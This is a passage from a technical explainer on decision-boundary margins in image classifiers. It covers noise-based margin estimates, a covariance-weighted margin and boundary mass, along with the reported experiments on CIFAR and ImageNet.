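For a flat boundary, the unrestricted margin exactly determines how often random noise causes an error. Suppose the noise in every pixel value is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of dimensions. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image end up across the boundary, the distance to the boundary is

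$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. For ImageNet, the boundary can therefore be about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy and still cause errors in only 1% of noisy copies.

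Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was close for most test images. They compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances larger than the formula predicts. The formula can be less accurate for individual images. For one panda picture, it predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.25 and a search found one at 0.19, but another search found a different error at only 0.024.

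A related result holds for any shape of boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, not from the original image.

Pixel noise lies almost entirely off the manifold, so the unrestricted margin is a good guide to the errors such noise causes, and the restricted margin isn't.

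The covariance-weighted margin can take both kinds of variation into account. Independent noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance in every direction, so the margin becomes

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma w+\sigma^2\|w\|^2}}.$$

With no noise, this is the covariance-weighted margin from before. When the noise is much larger than the natural variation, it is close to the unrestricted margin divided by $\sigma$. The ranking of the earlier classifiers A and B, with gradients (1, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 0.5), depends on the noise. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first two coordinates and 0 along the third.

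| Noise $\sigma$ | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A is the better classifier until the noise reaches about 0.49, even though its unrestricted margin is only half of B's. The noise objection is therefore a reason to include off-manifold directions in proportion to how much inputs vary along them. The covariance of the training images already includes their noise, so the $\sigma^2$ term is needed only for new noise, such as noise from a worse camera.

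### How much data lies near the boundary

A network can have a larger average margin than another and still have more images close to the decision boundary. If one network's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the average is 2, but 2.5% of the images are within 0.1 of the boundary. If another network's margins are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1, but no image is within 0.1. A small natural variation can therefore change some of the first network's predictions but none of the second's.

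Zhang, Shen and colleagues measure this directly by counting how much data lies close to the boundary. If the data have density $p$, the share of the data within a small distance $t$ of the boundary is about $\mu^+t$, where

$$\mu^+=2\int_{\text{boundary}}p.$$

The 2 is there because data can lie on either side of the boundary. $\mu^+$ is divided by the share of the data in the smaller predicted class so that a boundary around a rare class doesn't appear harmless just because the class contains few images.

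Their version for a manifold replaces $p$ with the density along the manifold and integrates only over the places where the boundary crosses it. Measuring along the manifold removes the effect of tilting. In pixel space, a thin band around a tilted boundary contains a wider strip of the manifold. For classifier A, whose boundary tilts by 76°, the strip is about four times as wide as the band on each side.

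If the decision boundary lies entirely in the gaps between separate class manifolds, the boundary mass is zero and the distance to it along the data has no finite value.

For data on a manifold, Zhang, Shen and colleagues also relate boundary mass to the number of labelled examples needed for learning. They analyse a simple classifier that takes a majority vote among nearby examples. The main term in the upper bound on its error is proportional to the boundary mass and shrinks with the number of examples $n$ like $n^{-1/k}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the intrinsic dimension. For $k=20$, halving this term would take about a million times as many examples. Neural networks can learn from fewer, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how error can depend on boundary mass and intrinsic dimension.

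The experiments used a linear classifier to separate pairs of CIFAR-100 classes based on the outputs of fixed, pretrained networks. Stretching these outputs by a factor of 2 perpendicular to the boundary reduced the number of labelled images needed per class from 3.6 to 2.1 on average. Stretching them parallel to the boundary made almost no difference, which agrees with the theory.

In a comparison of four pretrained networks on 40 pairs of classes, the number of labels needed had a correlation of 0.49 with boundary mass and −0.29 with the median margin. This favours counting images near the boundary over taking a typical distance, but the rank correlations were almost equal in size, at 0.27 and −0.24. Boundary mass also added little to a prediction that already used many other measures, raising the explained variation from 73.4% to 74.9%.

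The choice of distance strongly affected how the networks ranked. The covariance-weighted margin suggests rescaling every principal component to variance 1 before fitting the linear classifier. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking from the usual method, which scales each output separately. Networks chosen by full rescaling needed 0.33 more labelled images per class than the best choice, while those chosen by the usual scaling needed 0.10 more. Full rescaling gives the noisiest components as much influence on the fitted classifier as the largest ones, so these results don't show that the covariance-weighted margin would work badly for a classifier that has already been trained.

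Nobody seems to have measured boundary mass along an estimated manifold of images. A first version would be easy to do by computing restricted margins as before and counting how many fall below a small threshold. The first-order estimate might be accurate enough, because Mouton found that it works best for very small unrestricted margins. The images should come from outside the training set. If a network fits its training images almost perfectly, training may have pushed the boundary away from them, and the count would then be too low for new images.
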